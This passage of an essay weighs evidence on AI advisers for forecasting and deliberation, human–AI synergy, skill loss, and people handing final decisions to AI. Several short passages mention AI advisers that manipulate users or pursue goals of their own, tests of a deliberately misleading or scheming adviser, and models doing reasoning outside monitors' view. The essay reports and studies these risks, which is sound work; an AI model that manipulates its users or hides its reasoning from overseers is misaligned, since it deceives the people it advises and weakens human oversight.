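| GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

People with either version of GPT-4-Turbo made errors about a quarter smaller than the control group's. The deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. The good adviser helped more if you leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing speed, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight.

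It isn't obvious why a bad adviser should help. When asked directly for the number of migrants, it gave a figure 471% too high, while the good adviser's was 20% too high. Yet people who had the bad adviser did about as well on that question as the control group, so most of them can't have just copied its answer. Perhaps both advisers helped mainly by giving people a rough idea of how large a number to expect, since few members of the public know whether a transport share index stands at 1,500 or 15,000. In that case, the experiment is better evidence that AI keeps beginners from guessing wildly than that it would help a finance ministry, which already employs people who know such figures.

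The experiment also predates much better AI forecasters, some of which now rival the best human forecasters. A modern assistant would presumably give better advice, but its user might also have less to add.

Deliberation is harder to test, because a group's opinion can't be checked against a later result. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues trained an AI mediator to find common ground on social and political questions. Members of a group wrote their opinions, the AI drafted a statement for the whole group, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

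That is encouraging, but people can agree on a statement because it is vague, or agree on a bad policy. The participants also had nothing to lose by compromising. A well-written paragraph might not persuade farmers and city councils negotiating over water, who would have a lot to lose.

Neither experiment tested officials making real decisions. In 2024 Finnveden thought it was probably best to improve forecasting tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, because governments are slow to work with. Buterin says many of the politicians and civil servants he knows are already comfortable consulting several AIs. That suggests some demand but doesn't show that their decisions have improved.

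### Will leaders listen?

Good advice helps only if leaders use it, and governments have made little use of good forecasters despite having had access to them for years. Finnveden thinks this is because careful forecasting helps, but not enough for an outsider who practises it to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, so professionals feel little pressure to change their habits. He expects AI to spread more easily because its developers already score everything it does, and because it will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that people will have strong reasons to switch.

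Finnveden would also get AI companies and governments interested early, because people tend to assume that a reliable method will support what they already believe. They may therefore agree to use one before they know its results. Once a forecasting system has predicted that a minister's favourite project will fail, the minister has a reason to oppose the system. Finnveden would like a non-partisan agency to use AI to inform government decisions.

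This is a reasonable answer for leaders who are set in their ways. It works less well for leaders who understand the forecast and benefit from ignoring it, for instance because the damage will come after the next election. A public forecast might still help, since voters and opposition parties could read it too.

### Will the adviser mislead them?

Leaders might also listen too much. AI can already out-persuade expert humans in text conversations, and an adviser with that ability could push its users towards whatever its developer wanted, or towards goals of its own. Buterin replies that everyone should have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. He admits that giving one to everybody quickly would be very hard, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

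A guardian of this kind can be less clever than the persuader, but not by much. The experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by producing facts faster than anyone can check them. If so, a guardian could help quite a lot, because it could check them at the same speed. It would help less if the same company made both the guardian and the persuader.

Finnveden proposes testing AI advisers. One team would make an AI as subtly misleading as it could, and researchers would see whether people who took its advice noticed or ended up with terrible forecasts. If people were fooled, everyone should assume a scheming AI could fool them too. Independent evaluators could also check whether people get worse at answering questions about a subject after discussing it with a particular AI. He suggests making it illegal to pay to have an AI speak well of you.

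Schoenegger and colleagues' bad adviser was a mild version of the first test. It did little damage overall, although its users did somewhat worse than the control group on the exchange rate. But the researchers had only told it to reason badly. An AI trying to deceive people would presumably avoid giving figures five times too high.

### When everyone asks the same model

A group's average forecast is often better than most of its members' forecasts because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. If everybody consults the same AI, their mistakes may start to point in the same direction. Suppose n people make forecasts that are right on average, each with a typical error of σ, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

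σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 analysts each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by one point. Suppose an AI adviser cuts each analyst's typical error by a quarter, to 7.5 points, but raises the correlation between their errors from zero to 0.3. Each analyst is now more accurate, but their average is typically off by 4.2 points, about four times as much as before.

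In practice, analysts' errors are never independent, because analysts read the same newspapers and went to the same universities. If the correlation between their errors was already 0.3 before they got the AI, their average was off by about 5.5 points, and the AI's advice improves it. The harm therefore depends on how much agreement the AI adds. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether their assistants made the crowd less accurate and found no consistent evidence that they did. Their study used six questions and let people use the assistant as much or as little as they liked, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a civil service in which every department has to use the same product.

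Finnveden would like institutions with different political loyalties to train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the AIs reach the same conclusions. Agreement among these AIs would be stronger evidence than agreement among 100 users of one model, though weaker than it seemed if the developers had trained their models on much the same text.

### Tools that also help attackers

A system that predicts how a neighbouring country will respond to a peace offer can also predict how it will respond to an invasion. Forethought acknowledges this sort of problem and warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. It is particularly worried about tools for making binding commitments. If a government could program a machine to attack unless its demands were met, and nobody could switch the machine off, the government's threats would be much more believable. Its rivals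 might then race to make such threats first.

Buterin responds by favouring tools that are hard to turn into weapons, such as air filters and software that finds security flaws before a program's release. He calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. The approach works for air filters, but no skilled negotiator or strategist is as harmless as a filter.

Proponents mostly rely on several parties having those tools at once. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that defence becomes hopeless mainly when one party gets far ahead, since otherwise the second-strongest AI can help protect people from the strongest. He concludes that spreading the technology is safer than helping one well-meaning company or country win, though he calls his arguments speculative. Finnveden similarly thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition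 parties to get powerful AI advisers at about the same time, so they can check one another.

It is hard to see who would make that happen. The companies that develop the best models can use them first, and Finnveden himself wants some of the forecasting work done inside those companies because outsiders may be unable to keep up. An opposition party would then depend on a company's goodwill for the tool it needed to check what the company and the government were doing.

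## Whether people with AI decide better than AI alone

The case for AI advice assumes that the person who receives it adds something. A minister with a good forecasting system may decide better than she would without it, but worse than if she had adopted the system's answer. The system would then have augmented her without producing synergy. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI and, on average, have found augmentation without synergy.

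### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older systems that classify or predict rather than generate text.

Some experiments measured accuracy, others errors or quality. To compare them, the researchers converted every difference into Hedges' g, which counts in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread:

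g = [1 − 3/(4N − 9)] × (M₁ − M₂)/S

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, S is the standard deviation within the groups, and N is the total number of participants. The part in square brackets slightly reduces g for small experiments, where it would otherwise tend to be too large. If 20 people with AI average 76 points on a test, 20 people without it average 70, and S is 10, then g is 0.59.

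In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
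| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with AI would score higher than about 70% of people without it. This substantial gain supports the weaker form of the performance claim. The negative figures count against the argument that a person should be kept involved because the pair will do best.

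The table doesn't show that collaboration has got worse since 2024. The intervals overlap, and the second negative figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments on generative AI tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments out of 54, that figure shrank to −0.20 but stayed clearly below zero.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a rather strict test. The better one is identified after the experiment, so luck slightly inflates its score, and a hospital choosing between a doctor and a program may not know in advance which is better. Neither analysis can include work that a person and an AI can only do together, because both analyses need a separate score for each.

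### Choosing and creating

The results depend on the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 on decision tasks, where they chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The creation figure is weak evidence of synergy, because it rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a little insight and a lot of routine filling-in, which a person and a machine can divide between them. On most decision tasks, by contrast, the AI makes the whole decision and then the person makes it again.

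Whether people or the AI do better alone matters even more. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. The 2026 analysis found the opposite pattern for augmentation. People gained most from AI where it outperformed them, mainly on decision tasks, so those who benefit most from its advice tend to have the least to add to it.

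Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the average gain over the better partner, 0.22, could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone and better results against the better partner. Explanations from the AI made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test in new experiments. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

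The 2026 analysis is itself closer to automation than augmentation. AI agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the likely candidates and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and an AI model from a different company audited further samples. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small and two models can make the same mistake.

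Reliance on published studies may be a bigger weakness. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review is slow, many of the models in these studies are probably well behind those people use now. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, possibly because small studies with disappointing results were never published, so the +0.53 may be too high. The same bias is less likely to explain the negative figures, because journals are presumably more likely to publish studies that find synergy than studies that don't.

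### Why adding a person can hurt

One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

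A simple illustration shows how a weaker partner can do harm. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate how many months a building project will take, and neither is systematically too high or too low. The person's errors have a variance (the average squared error) of 1 and the AI's have a variance of 0.2. If the final estimate gives the person's view a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, its variance is

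w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 0.2 + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × √0.2

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and splitting the difference gives a variance of 0.30, which is much better than the person's 1 but worse than the AI's 0.20. The best weight on the person's view is one sixth, which lowers the variance to 0.167. Including her view improves on the AI alone only if it gets less than a third of the weight. Most people would probably find it hard to give their own view so little weight, especially if they had years of training and the AI was new.

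If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the person and the AI both relied on the same optimistic contractor, the best nonnegative weight on the person's estimate is zero. Weighting the two estimates equally would give a variance of 0.41, about twice the AI's. In this example, once the correlation rises above about 0.45, a weighted average that gives her estimate any positive weight is less accurate than the AI's estimate alone.

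A real decision-maker can vary how much weight she gives the AI. She can follow it on ordinary projects and overrule it when she knows that the contractor is about to go bankrupt. The case for synergy depends on her recognising such exceptions.

There is plenty of evidence that people find it difficult to avoid relying too heavily on AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

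People also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Suleyman's case for medical AI compares a system alone with doctors alone, but not with doctors who use AI. His comparison also probably exaggerates the system's lead, because the doctors were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or ask a colleague.

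People also can't easily tell where AI is reliable. Margondai and colleagues report that management consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within its abilities. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. Users also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared since, but there is less reason to expect that people have become better at noticing when AI slows them down.

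### When both have seen the same evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how valuable a second opinion can be. In it, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance that she is ill is about 6.5%. If both flag her and their mistakes are independent, it rises to about 83%. But if the AI has only looked at the same X-ray as the doctor and noticed the same shadow, its agreement adds very little, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

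Amin and colleagues model a person who makes exactly this mistake. The world contains many small clues about some quantity. The person has some of the clues and the AI has others, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, written τ, is one divided by variance, so it rises with the number of clues. The person knows how precise each source is, but she combines her view with the AI's as if they had no clues in common. Her average squared error is then

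1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's. The left-hand term is the error she would make if the clues really were separate, and the other term is the price of the overlap. The AI alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). It therefore does better than the assisted person once τ_A exceeds

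[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, the formulas give these results for three degrees of overlap:

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Person with AI is the best option when τ_A is | AI alone is the best option when τ_A is |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| 60% | between 0.40 and 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 80% | never | above 1 |

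At 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because counting the shared evidence twice hurts her more than the new evidence helps. At 80%, the hospital should use the doctor alone until the AI outperforms her, and then use the AI alone. At every level of overlap, a sufficiently good AI does better alone than with the person. The model also suggests that better AI won't reduce the overlap if it keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources, since it will pick up familiar and unfamiliar clues in roughly the same proportions.

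This case for automation depends on people continuing to make the mistake. In the same model, someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone, however good it became, because she could always ignore her own clues. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence, and training AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know. An AI for radiologists might point out faint shadows more than obvious ones. The model is still theoretical, and applying it to a hospital would require measuring the overlap there.

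### Designs that help

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out what has to happen for a pair to beat both its members. Consider a yes-or-no diagnosis. A doctor makes up her mind, sees the AI's answer and then decides, and she never departs from an answer they both gave. The pair's accuracy differs from the AI's only in cases where she overrules it, so

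accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = P(she overrules it rightly) − P(she overrules it wrongly)

Likewise, the pair's accuracy differs from hers only where she changes her mind:

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the doctor = P(she switches rightly) − P(she switches wrongly)

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so a better model produces synergy only if the doctor also settles disagreements well.

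The researchers applied this test to seven sets of results from clinicians and found synergy in three. Two of the seven show the contrast:

| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |
| Overruled the AI rightly / wrongly | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| Switched to its answer rightly / wrongly | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |

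(The clinicians occasionally rejected an answer that they and the AI had both given, so the accuracies don't follow exactly from the counts.)

In all four studies without synergy, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. By their own counts, though, clinicians in each of those studies wrongly overruled the AI more than five times as often as they wrongly gave in to it. They corrected it often enough but chose the wrong cases. Every study made clinicians commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have encouraged these errors because people don't like to back down.

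Another approach is to design the system so that people don't have to decide when to trust the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square at each step. An AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were close to the best one. A setting called ε determined how close. When ε was zero, the player could do little but carry out the AI's choice, and when it was one, she could choose any burning square.

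Players did best with ε at about 0.1, when they outperformed unaided players by roughly 30% and the AI alone by 2.3%. This may be because the system ruled out people's worst moves and left them to choose between close options, where the AI's ranking was least reliable.

The margin over the AI is small, and part of it may be luck, since the researchers tried 45 settings and reported the best. They also acknowledge that a toy game is only one task. But the result is important because it shows synergy where the AI was much better than the people, which seems to be unusual judging from the meta-analyses. The design improves performance by taking away some of the player's control. If she knows something the AI doesn't, she can't act on it when her preferred square is off the list.

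### What happened in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer during the games. The match ended in a draw, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

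The high point for partnerships between people and computers came in 2005, at an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of the two. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won against a field that included grandmasters with strong computers. Kasparov concluded that the amateurs' skill in managing the machines had mattered more than chess talent or computing power. For years afterwards, believers in augmentation cited the tournament as a model for other kinds of work.

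The advantage of adding a person didn't last. The programs of 2005 calculated superbly but misjudged some long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could overrule them and be right more often than wrong. Later programs lost most of those weaknesses, while people stayed much the same. Managing a program well was a real skill, but it was valuable only while the program had faults a person could correct. Players can still use engines in top-level correspondence chess, with days to think about each move, and they now draw nearly all their games.

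Chess puts people at an unusual disadvantage, though, because the player and the AI both see the whole board. The player has no private evidence to add, so the overlap, in Amin and colleagues' terms, is close to complete. A doctor, by contrast, can ask a patient whether she has been taking her pills, and a minister may know that her coalition partner is bluffing. These examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few real tasks resemble chess, but the human advantage in them depends on information that nobody has given to the AI. A hospital might have good medical reasons to record every consultation and feed the recordings to its diagnostic system, but doing so would remove some of that advantage.

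### What happens to people's skills

These experiments mostly measure how people perform while they have access to the AI. If people lose skill by using it, they may become less able to recognise its mistakes, which would weaken the case for keeping them involved.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at several centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If a loss of skill caused the whole fall, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients.

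Margondai and colleagues raise serious objections to that reading. The study had no randomised control group, and the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. It covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had got worse. An earlier randomised trial of similar AI had found no improvement in detection, so it isn't obvious that the doctors had a useful aid to become dependent on.

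Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a better-controlled experiment on learning. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. They did 127% better in practice than pupils without AI, and about as well in the exam.

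This experiment is mixed evidence for Andreessen's prediction of a patient tutor for every child. A cautious design prevented the harm, but pupils who did far better during practice did no detectably better alone. Unlike the doctors, the pupils had not yet acquired the skill. A chatbot that stops a beginner learning algebra might not harm the skills of a mathematician who learned it 20 years ago.

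When Margondai and colleagues published their review in July 2026, the field evidence that AI makes practitioners lose existing skills still consisted of the one disputed colonoscopy study, some small or correlational studies, and a comparison with aviation. Independent replications that followed the same doctors for several years, with and without AI, would be better evidence than more surveys of whether people feel less sharp.

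Research on earlier tools gives some grounds for optimism. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' skills. An analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults found that those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although cognitive decline may also lead people to use less technology. Generative AI could have a different effect because a chatbot can solve a whole problem, while someone using a calculator has to decide what to calculate.

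The comparison with aviation is more worrying. Pilots who relied on automation largely kept their ability to fly by hand, but they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Licklider reserved these tasks for people, and a doctor needs much the same abilities to overrule an AI correctly.

Margondai and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. Radiologists could do this fairly easily with old scans whose correct readings are already known. Practice would be harder for colonoscopy because the skill includes steering the camera, which requires a patient, and patients might reasonably prefer that the doctor use the AI.

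## Whether people will and should keep the final decision

Even a doctor who keeps up her skill at reading scans may find that her hospital no longer wants her to overrule the AI. A handover is the transfer of final authority over important decisions from people to AI systems. Whether it will happen is a separate question from whether it should, and many people seem to expect one without wanting it. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that this attitude is usual in his industry, and he calls it the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

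### Why tools turn into agents

One way to prevent a handover would be to build only AI tools, which answer questions and leave every action to people. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement wouldn't last. His simpler reason is that a system allowed to act gets more done than one that has to wait for a person to read its advice. A program that trades shares itself will usually outperform one that recommends trades to a person.

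His other reason is that freedom to act makes a system better at thinking. Suppose one diagnostic AI gets a fixed file of test results, while another can order the blood test that would settle the diagnosis. The second will usually be more accurate, even if a doctor still chooses the treatment. A system can also learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to search a database or run a program. These are all choices about what to do, so a company that wants only good answers still has a reason to build an agent.

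Branwen wrote this before large language models existed, and it has held up well. The best AI systems now search, write programs and check their own work while answering a question. But his point about thinking shows only that a system needs freedom to gather information and use computers. It doesn't need a budget or permission to treat patients. A government could let a forecasting agent read anything but take only a number from it, and the minister would still make the decision. She would lose the decision only if her involvement made the action itself worse or slower.

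Ball describes how that could happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his lecture, which he presents as his own view, not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and manufacture the goods, all better than competitors whose staff use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to give up control to the AI systems. If the same thing happened throughout the world economy, the market might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, even if nobody wanted that result.

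### When a human reviewer is worth paying for

Ball's example assumes that the managers contribute nothing but delay. To see when that would be true, suppose a person reviews each decision an AI makes. Write p for the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, q for the chance that she stops a wrong decision, and L for the loss she then prevents. She also stops some good decisions, with chance f and at a cost of G each, and her time and the delay together cost c. On average, reviewing a decision gains the company

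pqL − (1 − p)fG − c

Suppose the AI signs contracts with suppliers. A bad contract costs the company $100,000, and blocking a good one costs it $20,000. The reviewer catches half of the bad contracts and blocks 1% of the good ones, and each review costs $300. If 2% of the AI's contracts are bad, her reviews save the company an average of about $500 per contract. If the AI improves until only 0.5% are bad, the company loses an average of about $250 per contract by having her review them, even though she is as accurate as before.

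Costly errors are probably the best reason to expect people to stay involved in decisions. If a bad contract lost the company $1 million, the reviewer's check would be worth about $2,000 even with the better AI. Companies should therefore remove people from small, frequent decisions first and keep them where a mistake costs far more than a missed opportunity. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that poorly controlled AI is bad business. But the reviewer may not keep catching half of the bad contracts, because someone who sees one bad contract in 200 gets little practice at spotting them, and the mistakes a very good AI still makes may be hard to see.

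Liability matters because a company counts only the losses it has to pay for. If $900,000 of that million falls on a town downstream of the supplier's factory, the company counts only $100,000 and dismisses the reviewer. If a court would make it pay the full million, it has a reason to hire her back. But liability rewards companies for preventing harm rather than for employing people. If a second AI catches more bad contracts than she does, an insurer may offer lower premiums to companies that use it instead.

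The law can also require a person to make the final decision. Andreessen complains that ChatGPT can't get a medical licence, and rules of that kind can last for decades. It is easier for them to ensure that a doctor signs each report than that she judges it carefully, since a doctor with two minutes per report can sign whatever she receives. Legislators can also repeal the rules, and patients will press them to do so if people in other countries are getting better treatment for less money.

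Customers' preferences will keep people in some roles. Many people will want a human priest, judge or teacher no matter what machines can do, and some will pay extra. But a firm buying steel has little reason to care whether a person approved the price, and a large part of any economy is firms trading with one another.

Ball thinks believers in the silent consensus have overestimated how fast this would happen. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, he said at Harvard, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence against a very fast handover, but it concerns jobs more than authority, since a chief executive who stops overruling her AI still has a job. Ball also admits that he could be wrong, and thinks many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if autonomous companies begin to outcompete human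 ones.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from one firm to a whole society. It claims that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on human participation. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but institutions have also relied on human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, who can strike, desert, withhold their money or lose interest. If AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling or anybody planning it.

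In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, because firms make what people with money want to buy. Income from ownership might replace wages, since companies still compete for a retired shareholder's business. But this would protect most people only if they owned substantial assets and the state kept defending their property after they stopped being useful to it.

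Dean Ball is most worried about the state. His essay *These Parchment Barriers*, named after James Madison's doubts about whether written rules can restrain power, argues that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers, police and officials who would obey, and taxpayers whose work produced revenue. Autonomous systems may soon let a state use force without willing soldiers, collect its revenue from data centres and automate much of its bureaucracy. The state would then need its citizens' labour much less, so their rights would depend mainly on written rules.

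Oil provides a rough test of this link. Many of the governments that live on revenue from a few wells and terminals take little notice of their citizens. Norway is also rich in oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. So a state can still respect its people when it no longer needs their taxes. The example is only partly reassuring, though, because Norway's government still needs Norwegian soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state wouldn't.

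The cultural link is the hardest to assess. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce, select and even consume a growing share of stories, arguments and companionship. Ideas might then spread even if they don't benefit the people who hold them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a related worry, that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Most people don't understand finance now, but human experts do. If the experts no longer did, a citizen who suspected a mistake could ask only another machine.

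Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying and advertising, and a state funded by those companies' taxes has a reason to listen to them. But people who lost their jobs would still have votes, and an angry majority could correct the process by electing a government that taxed the companies and shared out the money. Much depends on whether voters act while the state still needs their cooperation.

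### The AI companies as a test case

If competition pushes people out of decisions, it should happen early in the companies that build AI, because they have the best systems, strong rivals and few laws that require a person to approve each step. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the figure is evidence of extensive delegation but not of a handover of final decisions. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. The speed-up that METR attributes to AI doesn't show whether people are keeping the final decision either, because it measures how fast the work goes and not who decides what to work on.

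People can also keep supervising AI while checking its work less closely. Suppose a company's team has 100 hours a week to check AI's work. If that work grows from 50 projects to 500, the company could still truthfully say that people supervise all of it, but the time available for each project would fall from two hours to 12 minutes.

The models may also be getting harder to supervise. Researchers monitor them partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they solve a problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that this may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

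Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Fully automating AI research would therefore go against Anthropic's stated judgment, which makes it a good test of Ball's mechanism. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" expects organisations to give way. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, roon claims that embracing AI has for decades been the best predictor of any organisation's success, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goal was. The claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and roon works at one of the organisations that succeeded.

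Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would give better evidence on whether people do and should keep the final decision if they also recorded how often people rejected or changed what the AI proposed, and whether they were right to.

### The argument from lives saved

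Some people think handing over at least some decisions to AI would be good. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes their argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

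Suppose, for example, that human drivers in some country kill 20,000 people a year, and that self-driving cars covering the same journeys would kill 4,000. If the country insisted on human drivers, 16,000 more people would die each year, and it would be little comfort to their families that a person was making the decisions.

To show that self-driving cars are safer, a fair comparison would have to cover the same roads and weather, and even a good record over several years might not include a rare disaster. A fault in a software update could also affect every car at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes one at a time. Engineers and regulators can work on these problems, though, and if they solved them, 16,000 deaths a year would be hard to justify.

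The car example is much less helpful for government. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anybody, and the police can count the crashes. The passenger still chooses the destination, and a regulator can withdraw the car's permit. A government choosing between a new hospital and lower taxes has no agreed measure of success, and it can't try both choices thousands of times to see which turns out better. Evidence that AI is better at reaching a goal, such as safety statistics, doesn't establish that people ought to have that goal.

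Many important decisions lie between the two. Suppose an AI that allocates donor livers would save 100 more patients a year than a committee of doctors. Saving the most patients might mean passing over old people, or people who live far from a hospital. A parliament could decide how much weight to give age and distance, then let the AI apply the rule. That would keep most of the benefit and leave the moral decision with people. Their control over that decision would be less secure if the AI were also best at predicting what each rule would do, because parliament might then approve whatever rule the AI drafts.

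According to Mills, Amodei told an interviewer in February that people will want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety are at stake, though society will need time to adapt. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

### The value of self-government

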